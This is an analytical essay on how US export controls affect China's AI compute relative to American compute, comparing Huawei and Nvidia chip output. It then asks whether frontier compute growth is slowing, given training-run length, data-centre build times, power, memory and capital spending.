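McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* (Council on Foreign Relations, December 2025) dates the controls on finished chips to October 2022, when the United States banned exports to China of AI chips at least as capable as Nvidia's A100. Nvidia responded with weaker chips for the Chinese market. In 2024 it legally delivered roughly a million chips to China, mostly these weaker types, while Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its own Ascend 910B chips, according to *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025). Within months, a tighter limit on finished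 chips therefore cuts into what was China's largest source of new compute.

Controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limit how many AI chips China can make for itself. HBM is a stack of memory dies that sits beside the processor and supplies data fast enough to keep it busy. The United States restricted its export in December 2024. McGuire cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Huawei could produce up to 1.5 million AI processor dies in 2025 but, because of the HBM shortage, could finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips.

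Controls on chipmaking equipment work more slowly, but they affect growth most directly. China's leading chip manufacturer, SMIC, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon. In a 2026 study of Huawei, Epoch AI expects no Chinese substitute until after 2030. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, half as many as the process that Taiwan's TSMC will use for Nvidia's newest chips. Blablová and Rahman report that fewer than half of the chips SMIC makes at the 7-nanometre level work, compared with 90% of TSMC's. China can still add factories, but each wafer provides less computing power than a TSMC wafer does.

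### Stockpiles and smuggling

A control with a known starting date gives the follower time to stockpile before it takes effect. Chinese firms accumulated about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM in the last months of 2024, according to Epoch AI. Huawei also obtained about $500 million of advanced wafers from TSMC through another company, Sophgo. According to McGuire, TSMC illicitly made nearly three million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024. Huawei's leading chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, contained TSMC dies and Korean memory.

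An export control does not take full effect until the follower's stockpile runs out. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its foreign memory in 2026, so a restriction imposed in December 2024 will not fully reduce Huawei's output until 2027. A growth rate estimated from the years between would be higher than the follower could sustain.

Smugglers continue to bring finished chips into China, but nobody can observe this flow directly. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) found evidence in indictments and press investigations that nearly 300,000 H100e had been diverted to China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of the true total is 660,000, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. In trade statistics for 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. Epoch AI considers this mismatch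 consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

Smuggling changes the follower's growth rate only if the amount smuggled each year grows. If smugglers bring in the same amount of compute every year, it becomes a shrinking fraction of a growing stock. To keep pace with a leader whose compute triples every year, smugglers would have to triple their deliveries every year too.

### Rented and licensed chips under the rules of late 2026

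Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent chips it was not allowed to buy, as long as they were in a data centre abroad. Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes cloud access as a path of least resistance around the controls. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips* reports IFP's estimate that rented overseas compute made up 24% of China's AI compute and smuggled Nvidia chips another 22%. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, calculated that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could be raising China's compute by more than 60%. IFP's 24% share corresponds to a 32% increase over China's other compute, about half King's figure.

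The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued guidance on 31 May 2026 that tied licences to the nationality of the parent company, according to The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole*. An industry source told Reuters that hundreds of thousands of advanced chips might have reached Chinese-linked companies abroad before the guidance.

On 16 November BIS announced a broader rule, in force since 19 November. A company now needs a licence to export covered chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the centre will give companies headquartered in China, or subsidiaries of Chinese parents, more than a set amount of computing power. The rule also covers access by companies from the other countries under American arms embargoes. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing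 performance (TPP), the American rules' measure of chip speed, or about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. Linked data centres are counted together. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops.

Exporters now also need licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick judged the risk of diversion there to be higher than normal (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Shipments to American-headquartered companies that meet reporting requirements are exempt. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Chips already in transit on 19 November can arrive until 21 December, according to *SemiAnalysis* (2026), AIAIAI.FYI's summary of that firm's analysis. The rule is interim and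 open to public comment for 60 days, so its terms may still change. The House of Representatives has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the government broader authority over cloud services, but the Senate has not.

Singh's *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms* reports that sellers have gone further than the rule requires, telling specialised AI cloud companies to drop all their Chinese customers, however small, if they want to keep buying Nvidia chips. Korea JoongAng Daily describes early effects on two Chinese developers. Moonshot AI abandoned a $150 million lease of data-centre capacity in Indonesia, and Zhipu AI had yet to release a model planned for November, whose release the restrictions could delay into 2027.

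The rental rule differs from other controls because it can reduce the compute that Chinese companies already use. Data centres can cut off tenants, while chips already smuggled into China stay there. If the rule removed the whole 24%, the ratio between the American and Chinese totals would rise by a factor of 1.32. For a leader whose compute grows 3x a year, that is a one-time addition of three months to the backward lead. King's 60% figure would give about five months. The rule would keep adding months only if rented compute had been growing faster than the rest of China's supply. That is plausible, but none of these estimates measures it.

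Licensed chip sales are the remaining legal route. In January, BIS (2026) replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips below 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth, which include Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The conditions in the Federal Register limit shipments of each product to China and Macau to half of what American customers receive. Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell and Rubin chips remain banned.

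Institute for Progress (2026) estimated that the January rule could allow exports of up to a million chips, with about four times the computing power that China could manufacture that year. Actual sales seem to have been far lower. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, about 2% of its revenue. At an assumed price of $25,000 each, that is about 100,000 chips. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that it had stopped shipping them. She gave no reason, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. Nvidia expects no revenue from data-centre chips in China in the following quarter (Mathur, 2026, *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval*).

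The January ceiling would still have slowed the follower's growth if sales had continued, because it is a fixed level of performance while Nvidia's best chips improve every year. An H200 is already two generations behind Rubin, so the same number of licensed chips would equal a smaller fraction of American compute purchases each year.

### Huawei's output compared with Nvidia's

With rented and licensed chips restricted, China's compute growth depends more on its own chip production. Epoch AI assumes Huawei accounts for about 80% of that production. Venkat Somala's Epoch study, which predates the November rule, starts with memory, the component in shortest supply. Somala estimated how much of each kind of memory Huawei could get in 2026, calculated how many chips each supply could support, and converted those chips into H100e.

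| Source of memory | Ascend chips in 2026 | Approximate H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese memory other than HBM | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Stockpiled foreign HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |

The chip counts are Epoch's median estimates, and the H100e in each row follow from the chips' published speeds. The rows add up to about 870,000 H100e, close to Epoch's own total of 880,000. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips in 2026 amount to 23 million H100e. Huawei therefore makes a quarter as many chips but less than 4% as much computing power, or at most 6% within Epoch's confidence intervals. The mix of memory is the least certain part, because Epoch inferred smuggled HBM from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors and calls that estimate highly speculative.

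Epoch's estimates for later years cover only the chips that Huawei could make with Chinese HBM. On that basis, Huawei could make just under 1 million H100e in 2028, about 1% of Nvidia's nearly 100 million. This 1% isn't comparable with the 4% for 2026, which includes chips with stockpiled, smuggled and non-HBM memory. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's 2026 output is about 120,000 H100e, or roughly 0.5% of Nvidia's, so its share doubles by 2028 and the gap narrows from nearly 200x to 100x.

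Whether export controls are slowing Huawei depends on the measure. Output from Chinese HBM alone grows about 2.9x a year from 2026 to 2028, faster than Nvidia's 2.1x. But Huawei's total output would hardly grow if it went from 880,000 H100e in 2026, using HBM from every source, to just under a million in 2028, using only Chinese HBM. The actual 2028 figure will probably be higher, since smuggling is unlikely to stop.

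Epoch splits the domestic gap into memory supply and the computing power that each chip provides per gigabyte of memory. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei can get from Chinese makers, and its chips provide 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte, so the total gap in computing power is almost 200x. In 2028 the memory gap is only 11x, but the gap per gigabyte is 9x. The total gap therefore shrinks less than the memory gap, because Nvidia's chips improve in the meantime. The gap in memory bandwidth, which limits many inference tasks, narrows more than the gap in computing power, from 71x to 32x.

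Two further scenarios test how much the result depends on memory. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it could buy from Chinese makers, it would make about 11 million H100e, or 11% of Nvidia's output. Epoch considers that implausible because the memory would cost more than $40 billion. The other scenario makes optimistic assumptions about Chinese factories, including an 18-fold increase in HBM capacity from the end of 2026 to the end of 2030. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030. The midpoint of that range is a seventh of Nvidia's 2028 output, and even the top is below Nvidia's 2026 output of 23 million, so Huawei would still be more than four years behind in yearly output.

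ChinaTalk put China's stock of compute at about 2.8 million H100e, including rented compute, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. If Huawei made 880,000 H100e in 2026 and that were 80% of China's domestic total, Chinese chipmakers would together add about 1.1 million that year. On their own, these chips would raise the stock by about 40%, or by 20% to 60% across ChinaTalk's range. Any faster growth would have to come from foreign chips, whether smuggled, licensed or rented. If China's compute grew 1.4x a year, and the leader was tripling its compute each year when it had China's present stock, the backward lead would lengthen by about 8 months a year. That is close to the most that perfectly enforced controls could achieve in the near term, because it assumes no leaks.

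### The Council on Foreign Relations' estimates

McGuire used a simpler method for the CFR. He assumed a number of chips for each company in each year and multiplied it by the chips' published performance, without modelling the memory supply. His median case has Huawei making 400,000 chips in 2025, a million in 2026 and two million in 2027. His aggressive case doubles all three numbers. For Nvidia he assumed 4.5 million chips in 2025 and 50% more in each of the next two years.

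| Huawei's share of Nvidia's computing output | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire, aggressive case | 5% | 4% | 2% |
| McGuire, median case | – | under 3% | 1% |
| Epoch AI, all memory sources | – | under 4% | – |

In McGuire's aggressive case, Huawei doubles its chip count every year, but its share still falls by more than half because Nvidia's chips improve quickly and Huawei's plans for 2026 included no improvement. By his count, the Ascend 950 has a lower rated performance than its predecessor, the 910C.

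Epoch later estimated that Huawei had made 800,000 chips in 2025, which equals McGuire's aggressive case, one he had described as double the highest public estimates. Projections of Huawei's output had been too low, partly because outsiders did not know the size of the stockpiles Huawei could draw on. IFP's comparison of a million licensed chips with China's output implies that China would make about 250,000 H100e in 2026, less than a third of Epoch's figure for Huawei alone. Feith, in testimony published by the Hudson Institute, cites another IFP estimate, which puts Huawei's output at 1–2% of the American total. These estimates of Huawei's output differ by a factor of three, but all of them put the gap with American output at 25-fold or more.

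CFR and IFP were arguing for tighter controls, so they had a reason to emphasise Huawei's weakness. Epoch's numbers are the most favourable to Huawei of the three, and Epoch explains in the most detail where its numbers come from, so they are the best basis for a calculation.

### A per-chip lag that stays the same while the ratio grows

Epoch's comparison of single chips isolates the relation between a compute ratio and a time lead from nearly everything else. The Ascend 950 performs 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second and Nvidia's B300 performs 13.5 quadrillion, a gap of about 7x. By 2027, when Nvidia's Rubin chips will be in wide use, the gap will be about 17.5x. McGuire found a similar increase, from about 5x in late 2025 to 17x in late 2027.

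Huawei's lag behind Nvidia hardly changes when measured in time. The Ascend 950 has about half the 8-bit speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022, so Huawei is about four years behind. Epoch expects the Ascend 970, planned for late 2028, to come close to Nvidia's B200 of late 2024, again a four-year lag. Overall, Epoch expects Huawei to remain three to four years behind until at least 2030.

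The ratio can rise while the lag stays at four years because the backward lead depends on the leader's past growth as well as on the ratio. With a four-year lag, a ratio of 7 means that Nvidia's chips improved by an average of 1.6x a year over those four years, since ln 7 / 4 = 0.49. A ratio of 17.5 means an average of 2.05x a year. The ratio rose because Nvidia sped up. The lag stayed the same because Huawei plans to double its chips' performance in each of two generations, which roughly matches the pace at which Nvidia passed through the same performance levels.

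The shortcut conversion would have been misleading here. Nvidia's best chip improved 2.5x in about a year between the two comparisons, so the shortcut divides the natural log of each ratio by ln 2.5. This converts a ratio of 7 to a lag of 25 months and a ratio of 17.5 to 37 months. Huawei would seem to have fallen a year further behind, and both lags would be shorter than the four years that the release dates show.

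The comparison is imperfect because the ratios count 4-bit operations while the comparison with the H100 counts 8-bit ones, and because the dates after 2026 come from company roadmaps. SMIC's next process will increase transistor density by only about 20%, so most of Huawei's planned fourfold gain has to come from larger dies, which more often contain defects, or from more dies in each package. If Huawei misses its targets, both the lag and the ratio will grow.

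The gap between the best Chinese and Western chips narrowed between 2018 and 2025 partly because Huawei used foreign components that it could no longer legally replace. In July 2025 Blablová and Rahman reported that the gap, measured in 16-bit operations, had shrunk from tenfold to threefold over that period. Memory bandwidth was growing 24% a year for Chinese chips and 13% for others, and they thought parity possible within a generation. But the Chinese chip in their comparison was Huawei's 910C, which used TSMC dies and Korean memory. Nvidia's memory bandwidth has since been on course to rise from 8 to 22 terabytes a second with Rubin, while the best version of Huawei's Ascend 950 has 4.

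### Domestic production and other ways round the controls

Of the developments that could weaken the controls, the most important is the growth of Chinese memory production. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, was devoting 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025, and SemiAnalysis expects 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. If the gap in domestic output halved every two years, as Epoch projects for 2026 to 2028, it would take about 13 more years to close from 100x. But in Epoch's optimistic case for 2030, Huawei's output grows 3.5x to 4.2x a year. If Nvidia's kept growing 2.1x a year, the gap would fall from 100x to between 24x and 36x in two years. The lead in yearly output would then start to shrink before the end of the decade, though from a very large starting value.

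Epoch considers Huawei most competitive in larger systems. Huawei's CloudMatrix connects 384 chips in one high-speed network, and its next system is to connect 8,192, while Nvidia's standard system connects 72. Nvidia's network lets every chip communicate with every other at full speed. Huawei cannot do this across thousands of chips, so the performance of its largest system will depend on the task and on how well the software keeps communication between neighbouring chips. Huawei has not published measurements that would show how well the system performs. Connecting more chips also does not increase the number Huawei can make. McGuire calculated that even his aggressive case would yield only about 600 of the 8,192-chip systems by 2027.

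Huawei's software is years behind Nvidia's. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips. The software could improve quickly, though, because the controls push Chinese developers onto Huawei's chips, and their complaints show Huawei what to fix. Better software would give a one-time gain in the useful work each chip does. If it doubled the useful work of every Ascend chip and Nvidia's software did not improve, then at Nvidia's present growth the backward lead in yearly output would shrink by about 11 months. After that, the lead would change as before.

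Assuming that the best Ascend 950 costs about $20,000 and a B300 about $40,000, Epoch finds that the B300 also gives 3.4 times as many operations per dollar and about the same memory bandwidth per dollar. The difference in operations per dollar would matter to a follower limited mainly by money, but Huawei's main limit in 2026 is the supply of memory.

Critics of the controls also argue that they speed up Chinese production. A company that cannot buy or rent Nvidia's chips has to buy Huawei's, which gives Huawei revenue and a guaranteed market. Korea JoongAng Daily warns that the November rule could backfire in this way. On this view, a control causes a one-time loss of compute but raises the follower's growth rate. If a control halves the follower's compute but raises its growth from 2.5x to 3x a year, the follower reaches the level it would have had without the control after ln 2 / ln(3/2.5)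 = 3.8 years, and is ahead of it from then on. If growth rises only to 2.75x, this takes 7.3 years.

There is little evidence for an increase that large. China named AI hardware as a weak point in its 2017 national plan, five years before the chip ban, and state funding for domestic chips followed. The Institute for Security and Technology found that licensed sales did not appear to be changing China's push for its own chips. In *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*, the Institute for Progress likewise expected that sales would add to China's supply and do little to slow its domestic production. If easing the controls does not slow the Chinese effort, tightening them may not speed it up much. But both organisations compared policies over a year or two, and a stronger domestic industry could take longer to appear.

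The controls may have the clearest effect on the direction of Huawei's research. Huawei cannot get denser transistors, so it plans to stack layers of logic, a technique it calls LogicFolding. The export controls do not cover most of the tools that bond the layers. The Dutch company Besi, which makes such tools, earned about 27% of its revenue in China in the first half of 2025 and 45% in the fourth quarter. Huawei plans to use the technique in phone chips first and in an Ascend chip only in 2030. Epoch expects Nvidia to ship stacked logic on a much denser process in 2028.

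## Whether frontier compute growth is slowing

Turning a compute ratio into months also requires a growth rate for the frontier, and that rate may be falling. The leading companies need more and more money, electricity, memory chips and construction time, and some researchers expect these needs to slow growth before 2030. The evidence so far is mixed. The growth rate of the computing power that chipmakers sell fell sharply after 2023 and has been roughly steady since. The leading AI companies' compute has grown faster, which can continue only while they can take over chips from other uses.

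### Growth rates by measure

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since the surge of 2023. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported some evidence of further slowing, but the slowdown is not statistically significant. It may reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by the quarter that ended in July.

Other measures give different rates, all of them estimates by Epoch AI:

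| Measure | Growth a year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power sold each quarter | 2.5x | since 2024 |
| World stock of AI chips, in H100e | 3x | 2025 |
| Computing power of the largest data centre | 3.3x | since August 2024 |
| Electrical power of the largest data centre | 2.3x | since mid-2024 |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3x | to late 2026 |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4x | to late 2026 |
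| Largest training runs | 5x (4x to 6x) | since 2020 |

The first two rows are compatible. After a surge in sales like that of 2023, the stock grows faster than yearly sales for a while, and then its growth rate falls towards that of sales. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. If the stock tripled that year, about 13 million of those were new. With sales growing 2.5x a year, chipmakers would sell 33 million in 2026 and 83 million in 2027, and the stock would grow 2.7x and then 2.6x. The 2.6x growth in compute capacity that Epoch AI reported in November fits this path, so it is probably a delayed effect of the slowdown after 2023 rather than a sign of a new one.

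Compute growth depends on chip prices as well as spending. Epoch AI estimates that chips' performance per dollar improves by about 1.35x a year. At that rate, Anthropic's 4x annual growth in spending buys 5.4 times as much compute each year, and OpenAI's 3x buys about four times as much. The improvement looks faster over a longer period. Epoch AI finds that Nvidia's GB300 delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as its 2016 P100, an improvement of roughly 1.5x a year. But Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their chips, and hourly rental prices rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, which Epoch AI attributes mainly to the two companies' own demand. If they paid 30% more for the same chips, 4x the spending would buy only 3.1 times the compute, and 3x would buy 2.3 times.

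Construction plans suggest that growth in the size of the largest data centre will slow somewhat. In June 2026 Epoch AI expected SpaceX's Colossus 2 to take the record in July with 1.1 million H100e. Based on its list of planned sites, the record would then reach 2.0 million in October 2027 and 3.7 million in January 2028, at Meta's Hyperion. That is growth of about 2.2x a year from the July record, compared with 3.3x a year until now. The July record was above the trend line, though, and the January 2028 figure is about 30% below it, which is three or four months of growth at the trend rate. Developers could still make up the difference, because the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

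Evidence on training runs is the weakest, because the leading developers publish little about them. In mid-2026 Epoch AI still listed the run for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* reports that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, on 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) says the run lasted 90 to 120 days but gives no source.

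A Blackwell chip has about as much computing power as 2.5 H100s, each of which can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the chips achieved 30% of their rated speed, an assumption Epoch AI uses in a similar estimate, Astra's run used 6 to 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. On that estimate, it was at most 1.6 times as large as Grok 4's run fourteen months earlier. At 5x a year, the largest run would have grown 6.5-fold over those fourteen months, to about 3.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

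These figures suggest that the growth of training runs has slowed a great deal, but they are weak evidence. The chip count may leave out later stages of training on other clusters, and another developer may have done a larger run without disclosing it. Infobae reports that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, expected the next run to use 400,000 chips, four times as many as Astra's. If that run lasted as long as Astra's and came a year later, it would mean 4x annual growth. But Huang gave no date, and he had a commercial interest in predicting larger runs because Nvidia sells the chips.

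### The room to reallocate compute

A use of compute that grows faster than the total stock has to take a growing share of it. The time until it takes up the whole stock follows from the formula for a follower that catches up, with the use as the follower and the stock as the leader. If the use starts with a share s, the room lasts

**ln(1/s) / (g_use − g_stock)** years.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their share was 25%, and their compute grows 5x a year while the world's stock grows 2.5x, their share will double every year and reach 100% at the end of 2027.

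| Growth of the labs' compute | Growth of the world stock | Share reaches 50% after | Share reaches 100% after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5x | 2.5x | 1.0 years | 2.0 years |
| 4x | 2.5x | 1.5 years | 2.9 years |
| 4x | 3x | 2.4 years | 4.8 years |
| 3x | 2.5x | 3.8 years | 7.6 years |

The second row is probably closest to the present. OpenAI's computing power has been growing about 4x a year and Anthropic's probably faster, while growth in the stock is falling towards 2.5x. Epoch AI gives an illustration for OpenAI and Anthropic alone in which their share grows more slowly. If they started with 20% of the stock and their computing power grew 4x a year while the stock grew 3x, their combined share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five.

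The 100% column is an upper limit that no group of labs will reach. Google and Meta use many of their chips to rank posts and advertisements, and cloud companies have committed much of the rest in long contracts. Google's and Meta's own AI labs also want more compute. Epoch AI thinks the five best-equipped developers, including Google and Meta, probably had less than half of the world's compute, so the five together have less room to increase their share than the three labs do. Some deals only move compute between labs. In 2026 Anthropic rented all of xAI's Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100e, which increased Anthropic's compute but not the three labs' total.

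A single training run has more room to grow, because it can also take a larger share of its developer's own chips. The 100,000 chips reported for Astra equal about 250,000 H100e, or 15% of the 1.7 million that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had at the end of 2025, and OpenAI used them for only a third of a year. It could have made the run several times larger without new chips by diverting existing ones from its customers and experiments. Training runs can therefore grow much faster than chip production for a few years, and an analyst who saw only the runs would miss a slowdown in the growth of the chip stock. Eventually the runs have to slow to the growth rate of the stock, unless the stock starts growing faster.

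### The limit on training time

Developers have also made runs larger by training for longer. Epoch AI found that training time grew about 1.4x a year among 38 large language models released since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.3x to 1.5x. If the compute used in the largest runs grows 5x a year, more and faster chips account for the remaining factor of about 3.6x.

A run can become too long to be worth doing, because algorithms and chips improve while it is going on. A developer that starts later can use better ones and may overtake a developer that started earlier. Suppose that a model must be ready on a fixed date and that training starts T years before it. The amount of computation grows in proportion to T, but starting T years early means using algorithms and chips that are worse by a factor of e^(gT), where g is their combined rate of improvement. The developer therefore wants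 the T that maximises

**T × e^(−gT)**, which is **T = 1/g**.

Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve about 3x a year and chip performance per dollar about 1.35x a year. The combined growth rate is then g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40 per year, and the best length for a training run is 1/g = 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. This matches Epoch's median estimate, which has an interval of 6 to 14 months. The trend in training time reaches this length in May 2027, with a wide interval of August 2025 to September 2029.

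Longer training times account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, according to Epoch's figures. At the recent growth rates of 1.4x a year for training time and 5x for compute, the share is closer to a fifth (ln 1.4 / ln 5 = 0.21). Once training time stops growing, the compute used in the largest runs would grow about 3.6x a year instead of 5x if nothing else changed. Developers can compensate by adding chips, building clusters faster or spreading one run over several sites. If Astra's run lasted only three or four months, OpenAI could still double or triple its training time.

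### Construction times

In September 2025, Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho argued in an essay for Epoch AI that compute growth would probably slow soon because larger projects take longer. Nobody knows what a thousandfold increase in compute would earn, and it would cost at least a thousand times more, so investors fund a smaller increase, wait for the resulting product, and then decide on the next one. The pace of these rounds depends on the build time, which Edelman and Ho call the lead time and measure from planning a project to deploying the model it produces. The step that determines the build time is different at each scale.

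| Main constraint | Compute investment by one lab | Build time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | close to zero |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

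Between the first row and the last, investment grows by a factor of 10,000 and build time by four or five years, so each tenfold increase in investment adds about a year. Growth slows because each round takes longer to build than the one before, and investors won't commit to the next until they have seen the returns on the last. A long build time alone would not slow growth, because if every project took three years, a lab could order three years ahead and keep growing at the old rate.

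The essay's main example is OpenAI, which then had more than $15 billion worth of compute, growing about 2.2x a year. That trend reaches $1 trillion around 2030, but with longer build times, Edelman and Ho put the trillion-dollar cluster at around 2035. The gap is this large because their delays accumulate as compute grows. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is 1.8 tenfold steps, which adds less than two years to build time, so a single delay at the end would be too short to explain the difference.

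A simple reconstruction gives the same date. It assumes that each 2.2x increase, which used to take one year, now takes a year plus the extra build time at that scale. A 2.2x increase is about a third of a tenfold step on a log scale, so each increase takes about four months longer than the previous one. The first takes 1.2 years, the third 1.9 and the fifth 2.5, so reaching $1 trillion takes about ten years instead of five. Growth falls from 2.2x a year to about 1.6x in 2028 and 1.3x in 2035.

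The size of the effect depends on an assumption that the essay states inconsistently. It gives "around a year" per tenfold increase as its best guess, but near the end says the increase might plausibly be four months "instead of 8 months".

| Extra build time per tenfold increase | $1 trillion reached | Growth a year by then |
|---|---|---|
| None | late 2030 | 2.2x |
| 4 months | 2032 | 1.6x |
| 8 months | 2034 | 1.4x |
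| 12 months | late 2035 | 1.3x |

Edelman and Ho raise several objections to their own forecast of a slowdown. Investors might not have to wait for a product if better benchmarks, or better laws relating scale to revenue, let them predict returns earlier. Companies can shorten build times. For example, xAI finished Colossus in 122 days, when a project of that size usually takes up to two years. A developer can apply for permits before it has the money, and a government could pay for everything at once, as in the Manhattan Project. Robots and AI might eventually speed up construction. Edelman and Ho still expect a slowdown because they don't think anyone can shorten build times enough.

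In the first year after Edelman and Ho's essay, the evidence went against their forecast of a slowdown. The reconstruction implied that OpenAI's compute spending would grow about 2x, but the company planned to triple it in 2026. Edelman and Ho expected Meta to finish Hyperion in late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch AI now projects that it will be the world's largest site in January 2028, about three years after planning began to show in Epoch's records. However, one year is a short test, and the longest build times in the table, those for chip factories, would slow growth only at larger scales. In a first sign of delay, Microsoft lowered its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion in October because other companies were late in delivering capacity (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*).

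### Power and memory

Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the power capacity of the largest AI data centre had doubled every ten months since mid-2024. In mid-2026 the largest known site had about 1.1 gigawatts. At the same pace, the largest site would have close to 6 gigawatts in mid-2028 and more than 13 in mid-2029. According to Edelman and Ho, the largest American power plants, most of them between 0.1 and 1 gigawatt, have historically taken two to six years to build. Developers would therefore have to plan new plants years ahead to power such sites from them.

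Developers avoid part of this problem by using several smaller sites that already have power. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how the cloud company Fluidstack is assembling 1.43 gigawatts for Anthropic across five sites, the largest of which is 430 megawatts. Epoch explains that a site with a large power connection, a finished grid study and permits is worth much more than an empty field, and that Fluidstack gets capacity sooner by working with several developers that hold such sites. This shows that grid connections are scarce, but that a company with money can still find them. It is unclear how many more it can find, since each deal uses up ready sites and new ones have to wait for the grid.

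Memory limits chip production everywhere, though much more tightly in China. The factories that make HBM also make ordinary memory, so when AI companies buy more, other buyers pay more. Globes' *הנתון שסביר מה מבהיל כל כך את וול סטריט* (2026) reports that expensive memory was holding down demand for personal computers, which hurt Intel. High prices are a sign of shortage, but AI chip production was still rising quickly. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of Google's AI chips in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second. The number of chips rose by about 65%, and the rest of the increase came from more powerful chips. These chips also use HBM, so the shortage had not yet stopped production from growing, at least for a buyer as large as Google.

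In its study of Huawei, Epoch forecasts somewhat slower growth for Nvidia, at 2.1x a year until 2028. If Nvidia's rivals grew no faster, growth in the world's yearly compute additions would slow from its present 2.5x.

### Capital

Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle build much of the capacity that AI developers rent. In June 2026 Epoch AI fitted trends to their accounts since the second quarter of 2023. Capital spending was growing about 70% a year, and operating cash flow, the cash that their businesses generate before investment, about 23%. At those rates, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years* (Murugaboopathy, 2026) reports that capital spending reached $556.9 billion in the first nine months of the year, exceeding operating cash flow of $542.9 billion for the first time in data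 going back to 2011.

The companies have already cut share buybacks, their easiest alternative source of cash, by 83% to $13.6 billion, so little remains to cut. To keep increasing spending faster than cash flow, they will now have to draw on reserves, borrow or sell new shares. If they instead increased spending only as fast as cash flow, by 23% to 29% a year, and compute per dollar kept improving 1.35x a year, the compute they add each year would grow about 1.7x annually instead of 2.5x.

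Analysts' forecasts in July implied a slowdown of roughly this kind. The Next Web (2026) reports that they expected the five companies' yearly spending to rise by $534 billion between 2025 and 2027, and their cash flow by only about $340 billion. If the consensus forecast for 2026, about $730 billion, was 70% more than 2025 spending, then spending would reach about $960 billion in 2027, only a third more than in 2026. With better chips, yearly compute additions would grow about 1.8x. But the same analysts had raised their 2026 forecast by half since January, when it was $485 billion, and their 2027 forecast could be as far off.

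Actual spending shows no sign of slowing. Four of the companies (all except Oracle) spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier and 22% more than in the second, according to Fitzgerald. The 84% growth is faster than Epoch's 70% trend. Demand also seems strong enough to justify more spending. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for model-generated text was growing much faster than the capacity to produce it.

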